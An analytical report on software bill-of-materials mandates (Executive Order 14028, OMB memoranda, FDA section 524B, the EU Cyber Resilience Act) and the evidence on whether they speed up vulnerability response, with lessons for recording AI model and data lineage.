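# What software bill-of-materials mandates teach about documenting AI model lineage

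## Software bills of materials and model lineage

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product and how they depend on one another. A component is any separately identifiable part, such as a code library (ready-made code that other programs call on) or, where AI is involved, a dataset or a model. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (Xia, Bi and colleagues, 2023) traces the name to the inventory of parts and sub-assemblies in a manufactured product. Since 2021, governments have asked software suppliers for SBOMs, mainly so that people who make or run software can find and fix newly discovered flaws faster. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries now propose similar records for AI systems, and experience with software SBOMs is the closest available test of how such records might work.

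A software bill of materials (SBOM) is usually compared to the ingredients list on a food label. *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from 14 other countries, adds a practical test that a user should be able to tell from the SBOM whether a given piece of software contains a given component. A flat list would pass that test, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) describes a product as a tree of components, which have subcomponents, and so on. Ideally, each supplier provides the SBOM for its own component, and these SBOMs are combined into the full tree.

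The trees are large because developers rarely write a product from scratch. They download free, publicly available (open source) libraries for common tasks like reading a file format or connecting to a database. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) found open source components in 98% of 947 commercial codebases audited between November 2024 and October 2025. The average application had 1,180 of them, up from 911 a year before. The sample is not random, because Black Duck sells tools for finding such components and companies commission many of its audits ahead of mergers, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a share as high as 98%.

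Most of these components are ones nobody on the development team picked. If a developer adds library A to a program and A needs library B, then A is a direct dependency and B is a transitive dependency, which the program contains only because another component needs it. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) gives the example of a Java project whose developers declare eight packages and end up with 127. One of the eight, a kit for building web applications, pulls in 47 others.

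The size of a dependency tree depends on the programming language. Arafat took 50 popular projects from each of ten ecosystems (a language's shared stock of packages) and found that Java projects averaged 5.4 direct and 74.9 transitive dependencies, while Rust projects averaged 13.7 and 15.1. Python projects averaged 4.2 and 6.1. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports a much higher transitive figure for Python, with averages of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies across 378,573 packages. Part of the gap arises because the larger figure includes the same package again each time it reappears in a tree, and part presumably comes from the samples. Neither number is wrong, but anyone who quotes "the average number of dependencies" should say which one they mean. For commercial software as a whole, Synopsys, a software company, reports in the 2025 edition of the audit report that 64% of open source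 components are transitive dependencies.

A list of components is worth having because of transitive dependencies, the packages that a team's chosen packages bring in. A team may not recognise the name of such a package when someone announces a flaw in it, as many teams discovered in December 2021 with Log4j, a Java logging library that mostly reached products as a transitive dependency. Teams also tend to lose track of the packages they do choose. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, in Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026), says that teams choose a package once and then do not monitor for updates.

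The campaign to get suppliers to provide such lists developed in open working groups that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, convened from July 2018 to 2021. Allan Friedman, who directed cybersecurity initiatives there, described the obstacle in Nextgov's *NTIA to Host Proof-of-Concept Summit in Software Transparency Effort* (2020): "No one was asking for it, so no one was supplying it." NTIA therefore brought makers and buyers of software together. Hospitals and medical device manufacturers ran the first trial, and the participants adopted the motto "crawl, then walk, then run", according to NTIA (2022). In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 required NTIA to publish minimum elements, the smallest set of fields and practices that an SBOM should have.

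### Where the time goes

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and publicly catalogued ones carry a CVE number. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found vulnerability management in 45% of them, more than any other use of SBOMs. A scanner compares the components listed in an SBOM with a database of known vulnerabilities and reports the matches. One practitioner interviewed by Xia and colleagues said the biggest benefit is knowing immediately whether a reported vulnerability affects you, "if the SBOM is accurate".

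Knowing that a product is affected is some way from having fixed it. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) divide the response into identification, evaluation, remediation and reporting. Evaluation covers two rather different jobs, finding out whether the flaw is present and judging how much it matters, and an SBOM helps far more with finding than with judging. So it is more useful to separate them, leave reporting aside, and write the total response time as a sum of four:

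*total time = learning + locating + deciding + repairing*

Learning runs from the public announcement of the flaw until the organisation hears of it. Locating is the search for affected products. Deciding means working out whether the flaw is dangerous in each product and how urgent the repair is. Repairing means installing a corrected version and doing any testing it requires. An SBOM helps mainly with locating, since it contains neither announcements of new flaws nor patches.

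Suppose an organisation needs 40 days to fix a software flaw: 5 to learn of it, 10 to locate it, 5 to decide what to do and 20 to repair it. An SBOM shortens only the search, so even a complete, instantly searchable one would save 10 days, or a quarter of the total. An SBOM that halved the search time would save 5 days, or an eighth. The largest possible saving is the share of the total time spent locating the flaw, so an organisation that already finds flaws quickly but patches slowly has little to gain.

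This arithmetic understates the SBOM's benefit in two ways. First, the organisation may not have to wait for the repair before it is protected. CISA's playbooks allow for stopgaps such as isolating a vulnerable system or limiting access to it. If the organisation does that as soon as it has decided, its exposure ends on day 10 with an SBOM instead of day 20 without one, a saving of half. Second, software passes through chains of firms. CISA and its partners point out that without an SBOM, each firm depends on its suppliers to tell it that a flaw affects it. If three firms form a chain and each searches for 10 days before warning the next, the last one finishes on day 30. With SBOMs, all three can search on day one, though the corrected component still has to travel down the same chain.

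The calculation may also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that the list doesn't affect the other three times. A scanner can report a match when the product isn't affected, and every such false alarm adds to the time for deciding. Suppliers can respond with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a given vulnerability affects their product. Without these statements, a long list of matches could add as many days to deciding as the list saved in locating.

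### How developers make a model

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small amount of code that uses them. Most developers don't disclose the details of how they produce the weights. The Allen Institute for AI does, which makes *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) a convenient guide to the process.

The Olmo team first collected and cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs and other sources, then drew a mix of about 6 trillion from it. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and the training program adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the predictions. The team then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. This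 produced a base model, which the team used as the starting point for several others through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data. Fine-tuning began with worked examples, followed by pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the scores guide further changes to the weights. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a newer model, whose developers released a saved copy of the weights from every major stage.

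Once weights are public, other people build on them. They can fine-tune the whole model or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base model. They can also merge models. In the simplest merge, each new weight is an average of the parents' corresponding weights, say 60% of one and 40% of the other. Developers also merge models within a single project. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran one training stage twice in parallel and merged the results. Some people publish quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Finally, a company deploys a model in a product alongside ordinary software, often connecting it to documents and tools that the model consults while it runs.

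Model lineage is the record of the datasets, earlier models and training steps from which a model was made. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) uses "model lineage" only for the earlier models and "data lineage" for the datasets from which another dataset derives. The broader sense is more practical here because a defect can come from either the datasets or the earlier models.

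In a hypothetical example, a developer called Alder pretrains a base model on web pages. An insurer called Brook downloads it and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions about claims.

| Item | What it is | Made from | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl-24 | Dataset of web pages | The public web | Alder |
| Alder-Base | Base model | Pretraining on Crawl-24 | Alder |
| Claims-QA | Dataset of 50,000 questions and answers | Brook's past correspondence | Brook |
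| Alder-Claims | Fine-tuned model | Alder-Base, fine-tuned on Claims-QA | Brook |

In software terms, Alder-Base and Claims-QA are direct dependencies of Alder-Claims, and Crawl-24 is a transitive one. Brook chose the first two, but it may know nothing about Crawl-24 beyond what Alder publishes. If so, Brook's record should list the gap as a known unknown, for example "source of training data not disclosed".

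*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines this kind of descent as a tree. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model was fine-tuned from the weights of exactly one parent. This definition requires two conditions that real collections of models often break. A merged model has two or more parents, so the tree becomes a more general network. The paper also assumes that no intermediate model is missing, which a lineage record would have to ensure.

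### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

CISA argued in 2023, in a passage that Friedman and Leiserson quote, that AI is software, so SBOMs should cover models and their dependencies, including data. This works well for Alder-Claims. It has named parts with suppliers and versions, and some of those parts came in through others. A customer who hears of a problem with Alder-Base would want to know whether a product contains a descendant of it.

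When a developer adds a library to a program, the library's code generally goes in unchanged or in a compiled form that still resembles it, so anyone with the finished program can check the list of components against it. Black Duck's auditors do this routinely, and found 16% of the open source components by matching code fragments, analysing compiled files or reviewing by hand, after automated checks of the declared dependencies had missed them. Training data does not stay intact in a model. Each batch of Crawl-24 slightly shifts the weights of Alder-Base, and no region of the finished model corresponds to a given web page. The model may repeat some passages word for word, but if Alder keeps no record of its data, nobody can reliably rebuild one from the model.

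Descent from one model to another is easier to check, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. In a test by Bin Adil and Aamir, a quantised copy of a well-known open model scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. So an outsider could probably confirm that Alder-Claims comes from Alder-Base by comparing their weights. This comparison cannot detect distillation, where a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, because no weights pass between the two.

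Friedman and Leiserson argue for listing the components of AI systems, but they concede that such a list cannot capture how a system behaves at a particular moment, when it may be drawing on outside documents, tools and user feedback.

Repair also differs. The usual remedy for a flawed library is a corrected version, but deleting a poisoned page from Crawl-24 does not fix Alder-Base, which has already learned from it. The thorough remedy is for Alder to retrain the model without the page and for Brook to repeat its fine-tuning on the result. Ettinger and colleagues report that their larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, and they estimate the cost at $2.75 million. If repair took 56 days instead of the 20 in the earlier example, the total would rise to 76 days, of which a perfect record could save 10, or about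 13%. This estimate is pessimistic, since Brook could withdraw Alder-Claims or block the harmful answers long before any retraining finished. It also assumes that locating would still take only 10 days. Where nobody has written down which models descend from which data, the search could take much longer or never finish, and a lineage record would then save much more than 13% of the time.

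## What the software mandates require

An SBOM can shorten the search for a flaw only if somebody has to keep one and the people searching can see it. Most of the rules that governments have written since 2021 are weaker on both points than their reputation suggests. Neither Executive Order 14028 nor the memoranda that carried it out required suppliers to create an SBOM. Many people believe that US law has required one for all federal software since the order, and companies that sell SBOM tools have helped to spread this idea. For example, Cybeats' *What Is Executive Order 14028, Who Is Affected and How to Comply* (2023) lists creating an SBOM among three measures that the order "requires organizations to implement".

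### How the executive order was meant to work

An executive order binds federal agencies, not the companies that sell to them. The White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021) directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidance on ten aspects of secure software development, including "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product". It also gave the Commerce Department 60 days to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM.

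NIST's guidance could bind suppliers only after two other bodies acted. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, had to make agencies follow the guidance. The council that writes the government's purchasing regulations had to amend them so that contracts required suppliers to comply and to attest that they did. Agencies would then have removed non-compliant products from the main federal purchasing contracts. This would have been a serious penalty, but it depended on a regulation that did not yet exist. OMB's policy of January 2026 still lets each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM in its contracts, which would make little sense if a government-wide clause already required one. The order was meant to lead to the requirement that many people believe already exists.

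The U.S. Department of Commerce published the minimum elements for a software bill of materials in July 2021 and stated that they created no new federal requirements. They set out seven fields that the list should contain if someone asks for one. A 2026 revision keeps all seven in some form.

| Field in 2021 | What it records | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who created the component | Now "component producer", since "supplier" could also mean a distributor |
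| Component name | What its creator calls it | May hold several names |
| Version | Which release it is | If there is none, the author says so |
| Other unique identifiers | Keys for finding the component in databases | At least one expected |
| Dependency relationship | Which component includes which | Covers components that another needs in order to run |
| Author of SBOM data | Who compiled the list | Now "SBOM author" |
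| Timestamp | When the author compiled the list | Date of the latest change |

The Department also expected suppliers to issue a new SBOM with every release and a corrected one when they find a mistake. The list should include all transitive dependencies, but the minimum is the top-level ones, in enough detail for a reader to trace the rest. If the supplier has not traced the whole tree, it must mark the gaps as known unknowns. It may keep the list confidential if it specifies the terms of access. Cloud software runs on the provider's own machines and changes often, so for the short term the Department recommended only that providers confirm they keep an SBOM internally.

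### The 2026 revision

CISA has since taken over the minimum elements, and it released a draft revision for public comment on 22 August 2025. HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security* reports that the agency received more than 90 comments. CISA published the final version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner organisations as co-authors.

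It has 17 fields instead of seven. Seven of the ten new fields describe the list itself: the author's digital signature, the name and version of the data format, the name and version of the tool that generated the list, the version of the list, and the stage of development at which the author made it. The other three describe each component: its licence, its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes) and the method used to compute the hash.

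The changes to the practices matter more. CISA replaced the 2021 rule on depth with one on "coverage", under which an SBOM should include every component, including transitive dependencies. The new text also states that there is no minimum depth, but a list of only top-level dependencies would still fail CISA's test, which is that a recipient should be able to conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them.

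SBOM authors must now also distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. CISA dropped the 2021 document's request that customers tolerate occasional honest mistakes, on the grounds that better tools have made SBOM data accurate enough to rely on. Customers may now count errors against a supplier when they assess its risks. However, the revision contains no test for missing components (TechInformed, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*). It also creates no legal duty, so a supplier has to meet the 2026 standard only if a customer or regulator makes it a condition.

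### From attestation to agency discretion

OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), a memorandum issued in September and known as M-22-18, required agencies to obtain an attestation from the producer before using new third-party software or a major new version of an old product. In the attestation, the producer declared that it followed NIST's practices for secure development. A producer that could not vouch for every practice could still sell to the government, but it had to name the practices it did not follow, document how it was limiting the risk, and draw up a plan to correct the problem, all to the agency's satisfaction.

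The same memorandum made SBOMs optional. An agency could ask for one when it invited bids, based on how critical the software was or on its own judgement. The producer then had to use one of the formats named in the 2021 minimum elements, and the agency had to keep the SBOM unless the producer posted it publicly. OMB told agencies to consider accepting SBOMs that other agencies already held, and it planned a shared repository for attestations and supporting documents. So even when the US rules were at their strictest, a producer could comply fully without showing anyone an SBOM if no customer asked for one.

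On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded M-22-18 and a companion policy, M-23-16. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, OMB director Russell Vought called the old approach "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it had diverted agencies from working out requirements suited to their own software and had neglected insecure hardware. The hardware criticism is fair, because M-22-18 dealt with software and how it is developed. The burden is hard to assess because M-26-05 gives no figures for cost or effect, though M-22-18 had also offered no evidence that its approach worked.

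After the rescission, agencies may still write contracts that require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the contract should specify an SBOM of the running environment. Agencies may also keep using the old attestation form, and they must still maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware. M-22-18 treated the SBOM as something to request at the time of purchase, and a list delivered then can be years old when a vulnerability is announced. The right to request a current list is more useful at that point, provided that the agency has put it in the contract.

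Suppliers no longer face uniform requirements. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes a move away from a single approach for all agencies. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) also predicts decentralised, agency-specific requirements, though their practical effect is still unclear. A company with 20 agency customers could face 20 different sets of terms, or none at all. Some terms will be demanding. For example, Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) says that companies seeking work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, will need bills of materials that document components throughout the supply chain. M-26-05 also refers agencies to CISA's August 2025 draft, which the final version has since replaced, so two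 agencies could both ask for "the minimum elements" but mean different versions.

### Medical devices

US law does require an SBOM for one class of medical device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. A company seeking permission to market such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM that includes its commercial, open source and off-the-shelf components. The requirement took effect in March 2023. After a grace period that ended that October, the FDA could turn away applications that lacked the required material. A company whose application fails cannot lawfully sell the device, so this requirement has more force than anything in the OMB memoranda.

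Section 524B does not specify how deep the SBOM must go or how often the company must update it. Nonbinding FDA guidance recommends the 2021 minimum elements and the date on which support for each component ends. Because the duty is tied to the application, a device that reached the market before March 2023 needs no SBOM unless its maker changes it enough to need a new application. Hospitals often keep equipment for many years.

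The FDA receives the list, but section 524B gives the hospital that buys the device no right to it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers share SBOMs with users, but they may decline. This is slightly odd, because hospitals joined NTIA's first trial to find out what was in their equipment. CISA's guidance doesn't help hospitals much either. 24x7's *CISA Issues Draft Guide Software Bill Materials*, written for the people who manage hospital equipment, recommends SBOMs as a key security tool but describes CISA's 2025 draft as voluntary.

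### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in October 2024, imposes the broadest duty. It covers "products with digital elements", from operating systems and routers to password managers and internet-connected toys. Manufacturers must identify and document the components in their products, including by drawing up an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies".

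An SBOM that listed only direct dependencies, the EU minimum, would name about 7% of the packages in the average Java project in Arafat's sample and about 48% in the average Rust project. Many such lists would have omitted Log4j. Manufacturers have other duties that may push them to look further, such as taking care that third-party components do not compromise a product's security, but the clause gives a regulator little basis for penalising a shallow SBOM. The French, German and Italian cybersecurity agencies co-wrote CISA's 2026 elements, which call for transitive dependencies as well. European Commission officials also contributed, but the document states that not all of its elements reflect EU law.

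The European Commission may specify the format and contents of the SBOM in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. Unless it does, manufacturers can choose among the common formats and decide how much to record about each component.

The Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, but its SBOM duty doesn't begin until 11 December 2027. Under the reporting duty, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For the 15 months between the two dates, the Act doesn't require manufacturers to keep the list of components that would help them find these vulnerabilities. The gap will remain for products already on the market before December 2027, because the reporting duty covers them but the SBOM duty applies only if they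 are substantially modified later. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the flaw in its product, so they may start late or never for a manufacturer that doesn't know what its product contains.

The SBOM is part of the technical documentation, which the manufacturer prepares before sale. The manufacturer must update this documentation "where appropriate" for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years, and keep it for at least ten years after sale. The documentation stays with the manufacturer, so CISA's summary that the Act requires manufacturers to provide an SBOM as part of it is accurate but easy to misread. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand the SBOM if they give reasons and need it to check compliance. They can also collect SBOMs for a category of products to study how far Europe depends on particular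 components, and pass on anonymised totals. If an outside body must examine a product before sale, it also sees the documentation.

A manufacturer that fails to draw up the list can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €50 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €5 million or 1% of turnover. A supplier that hands over a carelessly made list therefore runs some risk, though a list presumably counts as "incomplete" only if it omits top-level dependencies.

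The Cyber Resilience Act also covers some AI products. A high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, which include an SBOM. The SBOM clause doesn't mention datasets or models, but the G7 agencies' voluntary elements for AI cover both.

### Who gets the list

| Rule | Who must produce an SBOM | Depth | Who receives it | Updates | On failure |
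|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 (2021) | No supplier directly | Left to the minimum elements | Purchasers, under planned guidance | Left to the minimum elements | Removal from federal contracts, had the purchasing rules changed |
| Minimum elements (2021) | Nobody | Top-level at least | Whoever the supplier authorises | Every release or correction | None |
| Minimum elements (2026) | Nobody | All components | People who need it, subject to access controls | Every release or correction | None, but customers may count errors against the supplier |
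| M-22-18 (2022 to 2026) | Suppliers whose agency asked | Not stated | The agency | Not stated | None stated for SBOMs |
| M-26-05 (2026) | Suppliers whose contract says so | Set by contract | The agency, on request | Must be current | Set by contract |
| Section 524B (2023) | Makers of connected medical devices | Not stated | The FDA | With each new application | No permission to sell |
| Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027) | Manufacturers of digital products | Top-level at least | Authorities, on reasoned request | Where appropriate, during support | Fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

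None of these rules gives an ordinary customer a right to the list. The two that legally bind manufacturers, section 524B and the Cyber Resilience Act, require them to make it available to a regulator. Suppose that in 2028 a company sells the same new router to a US federal agency, a German bank and a family in Ohio, and that researchers announce a flaw in a library that the router may contain. The agency can demand an SBOM if its contract provides for one, but the family has no right to see it. The bank can ask, but the manufacturer may refuse, because the Act states that manufacturers need not publish their SBOMs. The annexes, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, require the manufacturer to say where users can find the list only if it has decided to share it. A German regulator could obtain the list to check compliance, but would have to respect the company's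 trade secrets.

One argument for this arrangement is that the manufacturer knows the product best, is the only party that can repair it, and must deal with vulnerabilities without delay under the Act. If it does so, customers may not need the list. But the manufacturer has to publish details of a flaw only once a fix is available, although it must warn affected users earlier if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In other cases, a bank that relies on the Act may not hear of the problem until the update arrives, and so lose days in which it could have isolated the router.

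Companies that build other firms' products into their own are slightly better placed. The manufacturer of a product meant for integration must give the integrator the information and documentation it needs to meet its own obligations under the Act. An integrator could argue that this includes the component's SBOM. But the integrator's own SBOM has to cover only top-level dependencies, which it can list without knowing what they contain. Three firms in a chain could therefore each comply fully, and the last would still depend on the first two to report that a library inside their products was vulnerable.

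## Whether SBOM requirements sped up the response to vulnerabilities

No published study appears to have measured whether requiring SBOMs made anyone respond faster to vulnerabilities. The available evidence is indirect and consists of a government review of the Log4j emergency, a comparison of open source projects with and without a scanner, a correlation reported by a company that sells scanning tools, and many predictions by vendors.

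One reason for the gap is that researchers have had little mandatory SBOM use to study. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), an account of a July 2025 meeting on government software supply chains, reports that participants agreed the SBOM language in federal policy was voluntary. Some complained that agencies could not force developers to provide a full SBOM without a direct government requirement. The same document also states that the 2021 executive order mandated SBOMs, so the misconception persists even among specialists. A study of US suppliers in these years would mostly compare companies that provided SBOMs by choice or because customers insisted with companies that did not provide them.

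### The Log4j emergency

The flaw in Log4j let attackers run code on a machine by getting a specially written line of text into a program's log. The US vulnerability database gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and the volunteers who maintain Log4j released a corrected version the next day. News of the flaw spread within hours, but finding the software that contained it was much harder, because the maintainers had no list of who used their library and other developers had built it into thousands of packages.

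The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals over 90 days. It also spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none of them reported using one to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Advocates had proposed SBOMs for exactly this kind of emergency, so the finding is the best evidence that the early lists did not work.

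The Board's statement covers only the organisations that used SBOMs, and it does not give their number. Some accounts of it are broader. According to FedScoop's *DHS board*, a news story on the review, none of the nearly 80 organisations had used "software inventories" to find Log4j. Inventories other than SBOMs did help. Israel's national cyber agency used vulnerability scanners and a comprehensive database of its systems, and the Board found that the organisations that responded best already had mature ways of tracking what they owned.

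The Review Board attributed the failure to the quality of the lists and customers' lack of tools to process them automatically. Suppliers described fields in different ways and left out version numbers. Version numbers matter because the flaw affected only certain releases of Log4j. If an SBOM names the library without a version, somebody still has to check each product by hand.

Few SBOMs existed at the time. The Commerce Department had published the minimum elements only five months earlier, and the first legal duty to produce an SBOM, for medical devices, was more than a year away. According to Sonatype's *State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024), about 68 open source components a day were published with an SBOM in March 2022. Even in the year before the report came out, Sonatype counted 60,813 SBOMs and almost 7 million new components, a ratio of less than 1%. Sonatype sells tools for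 managing open source components and runs the main public repository for Java packages, so it is well placed to count them.

Surveys of companies are more encouraging. ReversingLabs, another security vendor, cites a Linux Foundation finding that 78% of organisations expected to produce or use SBOMs in 2022, up 66% from the year before, which implies about 47% in 2021. But an organisation with one SBOM for one product could answer yes, and only 18% of the 412 organisations surveyed used SBOMs across nearly all of their business. The SBOMs available during Log4j were therefore partial, voluntary and often poor. They were of little use, but that doesn't show what a complete set would have done.

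One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks during the emergency, roughly a year of full-time work for 16 people. The Board did not break the hours down into locating the flaw, deciding what to do and repairing it. If a quarter of them went on the search, a perfect SBOM could have saved at most 8,250 hours, and if a tenth did, 3,300. The department also had to repair some systems more than once, which no SBOM would have prevented, because researchers found further flaws and the maintainers released four corrected versions before the end of December.

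### Did SBOM holders find Log4j in hours?

Advocates often claim that when the Log4j vulnerability emerged, organisations with SBOMs found the library in a few hours while others needed weeks. The claim appears at the start of a 2023 review of 200 internet articles about SBOMs. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2024) later stated a milder version as fact, writing that industries with SBOMs identified the flaw rapidly and responded more effectively.

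For this claim, the 2023 review cites two blog posts by security vendors rather than drawing on its 200 articles, and neither post supports it. ReversingLabs (2021) published the first less than a week after the flaw became public. The post predicts that Log4j would almost certainly appear on an SBOM, which would then guide the search. It doesn't report how long any search took or name an organisation that had an SBOM. ReversingLabs also used the post to promote its own SBOM tool.

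The second is Contrast Security's *One year after Log4Shell, firms still struggle to hunt down Log4j* (2022), an interview with the company's security chief, David Lindner. ("Log4Shell" is the flaw's nickname.) He said that many organisations spent weeks "finding and fixing" the library and that they lacked accurate SBOMs. The interview is a source for the weeks in the claim, but those weeks include repairs, whereas the claim's hours cover only the search. The post gives no figure for organisations that had SBOMs.

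The claim could still be true of some organisations. One with a complete, current and searchable SBOM for every product could look up Log4j in minutes, and may never have told the Review Board or written about it. But having SBOMs was not enough. A ReversingLabs employee later said that many organisations lost days because their SBOMs and system inventories were outdated and inaccurate. The 2023 review's list of obstacles to adoption includes practitioners' complaints that nobody had data on the value of SBOMs.

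### A comparison of Apache projects

The most rigorous study of a related question is *Software Composition Analysis and Supply Chain Security in Apache Projects* (Nocera, Vegas and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether open source projects that adopted the scanner OWASP Dependency-Check ended up with fewer known vulnerabilities in their components. The scanner identifies a project's components itself instead of reading an SBOM, then looks them up in a vulnerability database. The study therefore tests the vulnerability check that an SBOM is supposed to make possible, but not SBOMs themselves.

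The researchers began with 298 active Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that also hosts Log4j. They selected 18 projects that had adopted the scanner and 80 that had not, matching the two groups as closely as they could by age and number of components. For each adopter, they counted vulnerabilities just before adoption and again 264 days later, and they followed the other projects for the same length of time. They counted with a different scanner, Trivy, to avoid favouring the adopters. Each count included only vulnerabilities already public on that date.

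| Severity of vulnerability | Average change, 18 adopters | Average change, 80 others | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | −1.11 | −0.01 | No |
| High | −2.00 | +0.51 | Yes |
| Medium | −0.33 | +0.25 | No |
| Low | +0.11 | 0 | Yes |
| All | −3.39 | +0.75 | Yes |

Overall, adopters ended up with about four fewer vulnerabilities than the others. Nocera and colleagues conclude that the scanner caused a small but significant reduction. By their measure of effect size, adoption accounts for roughly 4% of the variation between projects. They suggest that low-severity vulnerabilities rose slightly because developers deliberately dealt with the serious ones first.

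The result is less certain than the word "significant" suggests. The change had a standard deviation of 17.2 among the 18 adopters, compared with 2.0 among the other projects. A single project that shed about 70 vulnerabilities, while the other 17 barely changed, would produce the adopters' figures. The 95% confidence interval for the adopters' average change runs from a fall of 11.9 to a rise of 5.2. The model behind the headline result assumes that both groups vary equally. Without that assumption, the interval for the difference between the groups runs from 12.7 fewer vulnerabilities to 4.4 more, so the difference could be zero.

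A project's reason for adopting a scanner could also explain the drop. A team that has just decided to clean up its components might install one as part of the effort, and the count would then have fallen even without the scanner. Matching projects on age and size does not rule this out. The researchers reasonably argue that Apache's common security rules make the projects unusually comparable, but those rules do not explain why one team adopted a scanner and another did not.

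Even if the effect is real, it is on the number of vulnerabilities, not the speed of response. A project can lower its count by updating faster, removing components, or choosing better ones to begin with. Some of the vulnerabilities may not have mattered. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) found a false alarm rate of 92.0% in its case study. All the adopters also volunteered, and developers who choose to install a scanner will probably use it more than suppliers who produce SBOMs because a contract requires them.

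### Sonatype's 264 days

In the summary of its 2024 report, Sonatype states that projects using an SBOM to manage their open source dependencies repaired vulnerabilities 264 days faster on average than projects that did not. (The follow-up period in the Apache study was also 264 days, but this is a coincidence.) If SBOMs caused a reduction of that size, it would largely settle the argument about mandates.

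The body of the report doesn't support this figure. It gives the same 264 days as the advantage of projects that belong to a recognised foundation, such as Apache or Eclipse, over projects that don't. The two comparisons could have produced the same number by chance, but a mix-up seems more likely. The report also defines its SBOM group as components published with at least one SBOM, which is different from using an SBOM to manage dependencies, as the summary describes.

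Even if the number is right, it could reflect which projects chose to publish SBOMs rather than any effect of the SBOMs. Sonatype's groups overlap, so the same project can publish an SBOM, belong to a foundation and pay its maintainers. Suppose projects backed by a foundation take 100 days to repair a flaw, all others take 400, and SBOMs make no difference to either. If foundations back 80% of the projects that publish SBOMs but only 10% of the rest, the publishers will average 160 days and the rest 370, so SBOM publishers will appear to be 210 days faster.

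Sonatype partly acknowledges this, explaining that it treated publishing an SBOM as a possible sign of better security practices. That is a reasonable way to choose a component, but it doesn't show whether SBOMs cause faster repairs. Sonatype reports similar advantages for other signs of a healthy project. Popular components get fixes for vulnerabilities about 50 days sooner than unpopular ones, and projects with paid maintainers resolve vulnerabilities up to 45% faster.

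Comparisons in the same report could easily mislead in the other direction. In 2017, some projects repaired vulnerable dependencies in under 25 days. By 2024, several averaged more than 300 days, and one took 470. SBOMs are an implausible cause of the slowdown, since hardly any components had one and the number of newly reported vulnerabilities had soared. Blaming SBOMs because their publishing tripled between March 2022 and June 2024 would be no worse than crediting them with the 264 days, which relies on the same kind of reasoning.

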